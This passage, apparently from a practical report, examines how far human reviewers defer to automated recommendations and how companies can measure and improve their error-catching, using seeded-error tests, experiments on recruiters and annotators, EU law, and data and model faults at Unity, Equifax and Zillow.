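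In the same experiment, time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. A team that sets prices or forecasts should therefore track both the number and the size of its errors.

Collecting first judgements can also change the behaviour a company is trying to measure. A reviewer who must commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation has to examine the case, the step people skip when they defer. The figures may therefore make reviewers look more careful than they usually are. The two-week gap reduces this problem but introduces another, because people sometimes give a different answer the second time even without advice. A company that uses a gap should have reviewers judge some cases twice without the system to see how often their answers change anyway.

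Two experiments on explanations show why it helps to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included example cases switched to right advice more often than people who saw only which features the AI had used. But they were also worse than people who had no explanation at keeping their own right answers when the advice was wrong. A single measure of reliance would have combined these two effects.

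*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance, which counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that explanations made reviewers better at catching errors, though a manager who saw only the combined score might conclude that they had.

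### How far people move towards advice

Many business decisions are numbers, and people often move part of the way from their own number towards a recommended one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they move, so it is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The manager in the earlier example expected to sell 1,400 bottles of water, saw a forecast of 1,000 and ordered 1,200. Her weight of advice was (1,200 − 1,400) ÷ (1,000 − 1,400), or 0.5.

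The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the manager had first expected 1,010 bottles and then ordered 990, her weight of advice would be 2. Researchers often count values above 1 as 1, and negative values, where someone moves away from the advice, as 0. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strongly people reacted.

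Logg and colleagues used the measure to test whether people respond differently to the same advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, advised them that it was 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. The true weight was 164 pounds. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs, the weights were 0.37 for advice labeled as an algorithm's and 0.21 for advice labeled as other people's.

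These results show a preference for algorithms but not over-reliance on them. The advice about the photograph was almost perfect, so people would have done better to follow it more closely. In another experiment, 671 participants received algorithmic advice based on the estimates of 314 people. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have abandoned their own guesses and given this advice a weight of 1. Participants gave it a weight of only 0.34, even though they preferred the algorithm to a human adviser. The paper also gives this weight as 0.66, but that appears to be the difference between 0.34 and 1.

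Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on the photograph task and three forecasts about politics and business. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. A company that measured only how little reviewers relied on the system would have rated the professionals as the better reviewers. Three questions are too few to say much about expert forecasting in general.

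To judge whether reviewers defer too much, a company therefore needs a benchmark for the weight they give advice. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should usually give the other's estimate a weight of about 0.5. A much better forecast deserves more. The average weight also hides naive advice weighting, in which people give advice the same weight whether or not they have relevant private information. A company can check for this by calculating the weight separately for cases where staff recorded private information and cases where they didn't.

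### What deference costs

Experiments that pay people according to the results of their decisions can show whether deference harms them. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports one in which participants' choices also affected other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment, which often led to worse outcomes for them and also harmed third parties.

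Harm to third parties matters for measurement because the company may never bear it. If a reviewer wrongly accepts a recommendation to refuse a loan, the lender loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. An evaluation that counts only the lender's losses will understate the harm from that error.

The effect may depend on the details of the task. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used a simplified version with 71 participants, mostly students, and found no difference in how often they followed advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a person. Participants saw the advice before they chose and did not record a judgement first, so the study could not show whether anyone had abandoned their own assessment.

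### When no single answer is right

A recruiter who follows a system's shortlist of equally qualified applicants has made no identifiable mistake, even if the system always prefers one group. Researchers can't calculate a catch rate for decisions like this, but they can still measure deference by comparing choices made with and without the system's advice.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI recommendations affected whom 528 people recruited online chose to interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Of the four equally qualified candidates, two were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI made balanced, moderately biased or severely biased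 recommendations. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The table gives the estimated probability that most of the candidates a participant chose were White:

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

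When the AI's bias was moderate, at levels based on tests of real language models, participants favoured White candidates at a rate that did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that in the severe cases, choices followed the AI's picks around 90% of the time. The evidence of deference is that the share of choices going to one group moved from 49% to 90% or 9%, depending on which group the AI favoured. The 90% figure alone would only measure agreement, and agreeing with a choice between equally good candidates is not an error. Practice or tiredness is unlikely to have affected the comparison, even though the round without advice always came first, because the balanced recommendations came later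 and gave nearly the same result as no advice for high-status jobs.

The participants chose among invented applicants they would never work with, so professional recruiters might behave differently. An employer could test its own recruiters by withholding the system's advice on a random sample of applications and comparing those decisions with the ones made with advice. In a survey that the university's article cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, but that review gives applicants little protection if reviewers reproduce the system's preferences.

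### Running a seeded-error test

Even where right answers exist, a good system makes few errors from which to measure a catch rate. In the lender's example, 35 of the 970 accepted recommendations are wrong, so an auditor would have to recheck about 550 accepted applications to find 20 missed errors. A seeded error is a known mistake planted among real cases to test whether reviewers catch it. The lender can plant 20 of these to get some evidence of how often its reviewers catch errors, without waiting for the system to make 20 errors itself.

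Someone outside the review team should prepare the errors, and a second person should confirm that each one is wrong. Reviewers must have access to the evidence against each error in their normal work. For instance, a test recommendation might be to approve a loan based on an annual income of £84,000 when the attached payslips show £48,000.

The organiser then adds the errors to the normal queue at random times, in the usual format, and spreads them across reviewers and types of case. Some should be cases where the system fails to give a warning it should have given, because reviewers who catch wrong recommendations may still make omission errors. The organiser also needs a reliable way to stop each planted case before it reaches a customer or triggers a payment. This matters most for systems that act unless someone intervenes, because a planted error that the reviewer misses would otherwise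 take effect.

The test must also measure how often reviewers reject correct recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The organiser can include some past cases in which the system is known to have been correct, or check a random sample of the reviewers' ordinary overrides.

If reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could be quite different. For a catch rate *p* from *n* planted errors, one standard formula for a 95% interval is:

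(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

If reviewers catch 6 of 20 errors, the interval for their catch rate is about 15% to 52%, so they might catch one error in six or half of them. With 30 caught out of 100, the interval is 22% to 40%, and with 60 out of 200 it is 24% to 37%.

Twenty seeds are enough to rule out that reviewers catch nearly everything, which may be all a company needs to know before it changes the process, but they are too few to show whether a change worked. If the team caught 10 of 20 in a second test, the rise from 30% to 50% could easily be chance. Twenty seeds are also far too few for comparing individuals. If five reviewers each receive four seeds, someone whose true catch rate is 30% will miss all four about a quarter of the time. The formula also assumes that the results are independent, so the interval would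 be too narrow if the seeds were twenty copies of the same mistake or all went to one reviewer.

The lender can also use the catch rate to roughly estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. Suppose it checks their overrides and confirms that 15 fixed real errors. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, there were about 50 in total, and they missed about 35. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the total could be from 29 to about 100.

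### What can distort the test

That estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones, but they are often easier because people tend to invent errors they would recognise themselves. In the résumé experiment, for example, Wilson and colleagues used the unqualified candidate as an attention check and excluded the rounds in which participants chose him, leaving 1,955 of 2,300. The strong deference in their results therefore comes entirely from rounds in which people had passed the check. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so rejecting him showed that participants were paying attention but didn't show whether they would resist bad advice.

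When planting errors to test reviewers, it is better to reuse ones the system really made, such as those found through complaints, refunds or audits. This sample still leaves out errors that nobody noticed. A company can partly deal with this by sorting the planted errors by difficulty and reporting a catch rate for each level. If reviewers catch nine in ten obvious errors and one in ten subtle ones, the combined rate depends mostly on how many of each the company planted.

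Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably look harder than usual. Keeping the whole programme secret would avoid this, but staff who discovered it might reasonably feel that their employer had tricked them. A fair compromise is to tell them that planted cases appear throughout the year, but not when. The organiser can also check whether reviewers spend longer on each case and override the system more often during the test than in ordinary weeks. If they do both, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

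Too many seeds can have a similar effect. Adding 20 to the lender's 1,000 cases raises the error rate from 5% to about 7%, which reviewers may not notice. If the system made only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, the same 20 seeds would make errors about five times as common, and reviewers who kept finding them might become more alert. Spreading the test over several months is therefore better when the system is very accurate.

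Even when nobody knows the right decision, a company can test reviewers by planting factual mistakes. A pricing manager can't prove that £79 would have been better than £74 for a lawnmower, and a lender can't prove whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. But a price based on the wrong competitor's product is a mistake whatever the best price would have been, and so is a credit score based on somebody else's income. A test using such mistakes measures whether reviewers check the facts behind a recommendation, but not whether they would notice a poor judgement based on correct facts, so the company should not apply the test's catch rate to poor judgements.

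## Designing human review that catches errors

A low catch rate shows that a review isn't working, but not how to fix it. One likely cause is that checking takes effort and usually finds nothing, especially when the system is good. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this problem and tested it on professional recruiters.

### When a check is worth the effort

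In the model, a recruiter accepts or rejects applicants, who are either suitable or unsuitable. An AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. Suitable applicants tend to score high and unsuitable ones low, and a number *a* sets how sharply the scores separate them. The probability density of a suitable applicant's score is *a s*^(*a*−1), and that of an unsuitable applicant's score is *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1). When *a* is 1, the scores carry no information about suitability, and as *a* grows, they get closer to separating the two groups perfectly.

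The recruiter can go by the score or check the applicant herself. A check always gives the right answer but costs her *C*, where a correct decision is worth 1. If a share *p* of all applicants are suitable, the probability that an applicant with score *s* is suitable is:

*P* = *p s*^(*a*−1) ÷ (*p s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1))

The reviewer checks an applicant only if *P*, the probability that he is suitable, lies between *C*, the cost of a check, and 1 − *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.1 and *P* is 0.95. Accepting the applicant without a check carries a 5% risk of error, and removing that risk is worth 0.05 to her, which is less than the check costs.

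Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. If *a* is 2, the AI alone is right 75% of the time, and *P* equals *s*. The recruiter checks the 80% of applicants who score between 0.1 and 0.9. She judges 95% of the others correctly, so her accuracy with the AI is 99.0%. If *a* is 3, the AI alone is right 87.5% of the time. She then checks only applicants who score between 0.25 and 0.75, and her accuracy falls slightly.

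| | Weaker AI (*a* = 2) | Better AI (*a* = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 87.5% |
| Cases the recruiter checks | 80% | 41% |
| Accuracy of recruiter and AI together | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy minus the cost of checking | 0.910 | 0.944 |

The better AI leads to more errors, but it is still the better choice when the cost of checking is included. Per 1,000 applicants, it adds about six errors and saves 394 checks. The weaker AI would be preferable only if an error cost the company more than 70 times as much as a check, whereas the recruiter behaves as if an error cost ten times as much as a check.

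A company whose errors are that expensive can make checking easier instead of using a worse AI. If a check took half the effort, the recruiter would check 53% of cases with the better AI and make 6.5 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 10 with the weaker AI and the original effort per check. A lender might make checking easier by displaying the payslip beside the income stated on the application form.

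Dell'Acqua's least realistic assumption is that a check always gives the right answer. This oddly implies that algorithm aversion never makes decisions worse, because distrust only leads to more checks. Dell'Acqua acknowledges the simplification and argues that the same tension would remain if checks were helpful but fallible. But if reviewers are less accurate than the AI, checking more can lead them to override it more often and make decisions worse.

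### What happened with real recruiters

Dell’Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three versions, and told those with AI how accurate their version was. The "bad" AI was right about 75% of the time, the "good" one about 85%, and the third, included as a benchmark, was always right.

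The first 12 résumés were for practice. The table gives results for the other 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Each AI's accuracy and time figures are the average without AI plus that AI's estimated effect.

| Recruiters' AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the AI | Seconds per résumé |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20 |
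| Bad | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 50% longer on each résumé than those with the good one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Their decisions were one percentage point more accurate, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). They also did better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that result was borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). According to the abstract, recruiters with the bad AI learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored résumés and 3.1 in the second.

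Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the good AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had left its recommendations alone. They changed enough of the correct ones to bring accuracy down to 74%. Recruiters with the bad AI barely improved on its 75%, and even those with perfect recommendations only matched the good AI's 85%. For a simple prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters rather than try to keep them alert. The task suits his argument because the AI and the résumés drew on the same survey and the recruiters had little private information to add.

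Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with no AI, by a margin that could be due to chance.

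The experiment gives good evidence that people look longer when they believe a system is weaker, but little evidence that they make better decisions. It gives no good reason to buy a worse system. No replication seems to have appeared. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from the business school where Dell'Acqua works, still cites the 2022 working paper and calls its results clear and striking. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) repeats the finding as background to a different study of recruiting.

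### Warning reviewers and holding them responsible

The descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Dell'Acqua told one group that their AI had performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other that theirs had performed "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suggests testing whether describing a good system more modestly would be enough to keep people attentive. *Check the box!* (2023) reports an experiment that tested a stronger measure, an explicit warning.

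The 93 participants, mostly students, played the part of HR staff. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the applicant's degree. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

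One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Instructions | Detail pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job | Rating of own decisions, out of 5 |
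| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some measures of checking, such as the number of detail pages opened for the first job, but it didn't significantly improve the choices. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or choices. Every group got more than four out of five choices right, so the task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement. People who read the warning rated their decisions more highly than the basic group did, although they hadn't chosen better. If a company asked its reviewers whether such a warning had helped, they might sincerely say yes even if it hadn't.

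Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, ran a similar experiment, also at the University of Graz. Participants paid more attention to applicants the AI had ranked higher, and those who searched more intensively chose better. Reminding participants of their responsibility or of the AI's shortcomings did not change the relationship between how they searched and how well they chose.

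According to *Check the box!*, Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the explanation that people defer to a machine because they share responsibility with it. However, the students in Graz who read the responsibility notice felt more responsible than the basic group (3.50 against 2.64 out of 5) but didn't check significantly more.

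The 2023 paper suggests that accountability works when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer for the result. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the students expected questions about their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a paragraph of instructions creates less accountability than a manager who regularly asks to see the evidence. The experiment didn't test accountability to such a manager.

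Letting reviewers experience the system's errors may work better than giving them a written warning. The same paper cites studies by Bahner, Manzey and colleagues in which people trained with a system that made errors and relied on it less in the later test. It recommends planting errors in a live system and pointing them out to anyone who misses them. A company that already runs seeded-error tests could do this with little extra work by showing reviewers the planted errors afterwards, along with the evidence they could have used to catch them.

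### Making corrections easier

The annotation experiment with 2,784 people mentioned in the first section gives the best evidence on how the effort of making a correction affects reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to enter the right one.

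Participants who had to enter the right figure accepted more wrong figures than those who could simply mark an error, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. The extra step therefore discouraged both correct and incorrect overrides.

Whether a company should make overrides easy depends on whether a missed error or a needless override does more harm. A fraud team that loses thousands of pounds on a missed case and a few minutes on a false alarm should let reviewers flag a payment with one click and leave the investigation to someone else. A pricing team whose staff make many needless changes might require them to enter a replacement price and a reason. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found that people's adjustments to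 an algorithm's recommendations reduced the quality of the final decisions, so making adjustments easier does not always help.

The kind of error affected how often participants caught it much more than the extra step did. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they needed to understand the emissions-counting rules to spot, although those rules were printed on every screen. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but participants had to know how companies account for purchased electricity to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly.

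Many participants lacked the knowledge needed to catch the conceptual errors. If a lender finds the same pattern with its seeded errors, it should teach reviewers how the system defines income before telling them to concentrate. It could also send the cases that depend on that definition to specialists.

Beck and colleagues also offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, which made no difference to accuracy. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so the result is weak evidence about larger rewards. The researchers also made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which didn't affect later accuracy. Unlike in the training studies, participants had to notice the early errors themselves.

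Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall. They caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A company could apply this result by not staffing a review entirely with enthusiasts, such as the team that chose the system. Hiring for scepticism would be cruder, because the researchers measured people's attitudes rather than assigning them, and sceptics may differ in other ways.

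### Judging first, or seeing an explanation

Asking reviewers for their own judgement first makes them examine each case and helps to measure how much they defer to the system. The HBS AI Institute suggests designing systems that prompt people to engage before they see a recommendation.

Reviewers who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice may still not use that advice well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in patients' recordings, then saw an AI's suggestions and could revise their work. Although the AI was about as accurate as a human expert, most of the experts were unable to use its suggestions effectively. One ended up missing the fewest events but also added many false ones, mostly by accepting the AI's suggestions.

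The evidence from personnel selection is only indirect. *Check the box!* cites a study by Langer and colleagues in which people who assessed applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions than those who saw the ranking first. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, as the students who read the warning showed. Judging first also takes as much work as having no system, so a company would probably reserve it for expensive decisions and a random sample of ordinary ones.

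Explanations take less of the reviewer's time, but the evidence that they help catch errors is weaker. In the experiments described in the previous section, they helped people accept correct advice but didn't make them better at rejecting wrong advice. *Check the box!* tested a simpler form of detail by giving some participants a single matching score for each applicant and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw separate ratings stayed on the opening page longer, but they opened no more of the underlying evidence and chose no better. The paper still advises companies to avoid single scores, which goes further than its results support.

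A company can also have AI collect evidence and leave the assessment to people, so that they aren't just approving the AI's decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which either an AI or a person interviewed applicants, and human recruiters evaluated them and made the hiring decisions. Among the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one or the other, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. These outcomes don't measure how many errors the recruiters caught.

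### Workload and second reviewers

These designs help only if reviewers have time to use them. Hotel managers in a study by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner found it difficult to adjust room prices because their software produced so many recommendations, according to the University of Salzburg's summary, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*. Companies also can't assume that the system will free up the time. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters often described generative AI as creating as much work as it saved. Some regretted sending AI-written messages without even skimming them.

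A company can calculate how many recommendations its reviewers have time to check properly. Suppose an analyst has six hours to review 600 recommended prices, or 36 seconds for each. A proper check takes four minutes, so she could do 90. If 30 of the 600 prices are wrong and a proper check catches 80% of errors, checking 90 at random would catch three or four. If the 90 largest price changes contained 15 of the errors, checking those would catch 12. She should still check some randomly chosen small changes, because otherwise nobody will notice if errors become more common among them.

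The direct evidence for adding a second reviewer instead is poor. According to *Check the box!*, Skitka and colleagues compared crews with individuals in another flight simulation in 2000 and found both equally subject to automation bias. Crew members may rely on each other much as one person relies on the machine.

Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would raise the total to 51% if each reviewer's misses were independent of the other's. But suppose half the errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 55% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Then the second reviewer raises the total to only about 45%, and nine in ten of the hard errors still get through. The gain may be smaller still if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the case.

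Agreement between two reviewers can also mislead if both have seen the system's recommendation. Beck and colleagues make this point about annotators. A second reviewer would provide a more independent check by working from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

The second check can also be of a different kind from the first. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites experiments by Takano in which human checks and instructions in the AI's prompt each reduced different kinds of unsupported claim in résumé content, although neither removed every subtle error. A company might similarly use a software rule to block any price below cost and have people check whether the system has matched the right product.

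### What reviewers lose by disagreeing

Reviewers may spot an error and still approve it because disagreeing is risky for them. In a laboratory experiment by researchers at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, decision-makers chose whether to follow an AI's recommendation or their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. Managers paid less to people who did not follow the AI, even when this led to better decisions (reported in Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct*, 2025).

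The study's press release, ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, concludes that fear of such penalties makes employees over-rely on AI. That is plausible, but the release doesn't give the sample size or the size of the penalties. Both headlines describe workers being punished, although the evidence concerns bonuses in a laboratory and doesn't show whether, or how often, employers do the same.

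Unequal blame can change a reviewer's decision. In an invented example, an analyst believes there is a 70% chance that a recommended price is wrong. If she follows the recommendation and it is wrong, she loses £50 of her bonus, because everyone accepts that the system made the mistake. If she overrides it and it was right, she loses £200. Her expected loss is £35 if she follows it and £60 if she overrides it, so she approves a price she thinks is probably wrong. She would need to be more than 80% sure of the error for overriding to be worth the risk to her.

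The same thing can happen without a bonus. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. A doctor, for instance, may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. Training her to spot more errors would do little good if she is already afraid to act on the ones she finds.

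To remove the difference in blame, a manager has to examine accepted recommendations as closely as overrides. Many companies ask for a written reason only when someone disagrees with the system, which makes disagreeing more work and more visible. A manager could instead review a random sample of accepted recommendations and overrides, and judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. Hiding the system's recommendation from the manager until he has judged the reviewer's decision might also help. The Frankfurt and Berlin researchers varied how many recommendations managers could see, so their experiment could help test this, but the press release doesn't report the effect.

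### What the law requires of a reviewer

Human review can benefit a company even if it catches no errors. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's decision to reject them. An employer could gain that goodwill with a review that takes seconds, but European law makes such a nominal review risky when the decision seriously affects someone.

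Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. *Check the box!* cites the legal scholars Malgieri and Comandé for the view that a person must actively assess the case rather than passively approve the result. On this reading, if a recruiter approves every automated rejection without reading it, those decisions still fall under Article 22.

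The EU Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. This may be so even when the lender's staff make the final decision, depending on how much the score influences them in practice. How often staff depart from the score, and why, would be relevant evidence.

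Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) summarises it. Article 14 also says that these people should be able to remain aware of the tendency towards automation bias. High-risk uses include personnel selection, but a system that only sets the price of lawnmowers would not normally count.

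These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Telling reviewers about automation bias may not be enough to meet them, since the students in Graz who read a warning about errors opened more pages but did not make better choices. To show that its oversight works, an employer would need records of what reviewers looked at and evidence that they catch errors.

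## Checking the data and models behind automated prices, scores and bids

Some faults don't show when a reviewer checks one case at a time. Suppose the garden-tools retailer's system starts setting every price 3% too low. A lawnmower at £291 looks as sensible as one at £300, the price list has no gaps, and customers don't complain about the lower prices. The retailer will find the fault only if someone compares prices or margins with a standard that doesn't come from the system.

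Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to catch wrong answers because it usually tests only whether a system is running, so these errors can last a long time. Between February 2022 and May 2023, the American credit-reporting company Equifax sent about 250,000 people letters stating that it was still investigating their disputes when it had already finished. The figures come from the *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. Each letter was plausible by itself, so anyone checking it would have had to look up the dispute to find the error.

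A wrong automated price, score or bid may come from bad data, a coding error, or a model that no longer fits its market. The repair depends on the cause, since cleaning the data won't fix a coding error, and correcting the code won't fix a model trained on a market that has since changed. A technical fault isn't enough to show that people trusted the system too much. There must also be evidence that someone could have seen the problem and didn't look, or saw it and followed the system anyway.

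### Bad data at Unity

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside them. According to *Story Stocks*, an investor news page, Unity's Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to set a bid each time an app requests an advertisement. As with other automated bidding, people can find errors only in the totals.

According to Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), a platform fault made the Pinpointer less accurate early that year, and Unity lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. Growth in the division that includes advertising slowed sharply in February and March after a strong January. In May, Unity estimated that the problems would cost it $110 million in 2022, with about 60% of that in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covers both problems and the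 new products delayed while staff dealt with them, so the cost of the bad data alone is unknown.

The losses continued for months because removing bad data does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain the model and then wait for customers to increase their spending again. (A system's own mistakes can also enter its training data, which makes them harder to find.)

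Unity did not tell investors who noticed the problem, exactly when, or what was wrong with the customer's data. Its chief executive said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency" and was now adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems. This suggests the earlier checks were weak, which would fit automation complacency. But there is no evidence that anyone saw a warning and trusted the tool instead, so the case shows a technical fault but little about how people behaved.

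### Test code at Equifax

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on the date, such as whether someone has been 60 days late paying a credit card. After the change, the server worked out these facts from a fixed date instead of the current one, so the scoring formulas ran correctly on wrong inputs. For example, if a model counted payments missed in the last two years and the server's date were a year old, the model would still penalise someone for a payment missed two and a half years ago.

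The error lasted until 8 April, about three weeks. Equifax later calculated that the error had lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 or more. The CFPB concluded that thousands of them may have received worse credit offers. It also found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. Equifax agreed to a $15 million penalty. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the penalty also covered failures in how the company handled disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

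The consent order does not record who discovered the scoring error. It probably wasn't the lenders' staff, because a loan officer who saw a score of 640 had no easy way to know it should have been 660. Accepting that score was therefore not automation bias. Equifax was better placed to find the fault because it had the old code and could compare the two sets of scores. The evidence suggests a coding fault and inadequate testing, but it does not show that anyone deferred to the system.

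Stopping a fault is also quicker than repairing the harm it caused. In the same month, another coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

### A changing market at Zillow

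Drift is a change in the world or the data that makes a model's learned relationships less accurate. The property website Zillow gave drift as its main explanation for closing Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. To make an offer, Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later.

In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced it had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter and to cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. The $304 million is roughly $31,000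 for each home bought that quarter.

Investors who sued the company gave a different account, set out in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (Zilly, 2022), the judge's ruling on whether the case could continue. They alleged that in early 2021 Zillow was underestimating how fast prices were rising and missing its targets for buying homes. It then began a programme called Project Ketchup, which raised offers above the level that its algorithm and pricing analysts indicated, allegedly by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August. A later ruling, included in the *Appendix* that Zillow filed with the US Supreme Court (2026), describes increases of up to 7% and purchases that more than doubled in a single quarter.

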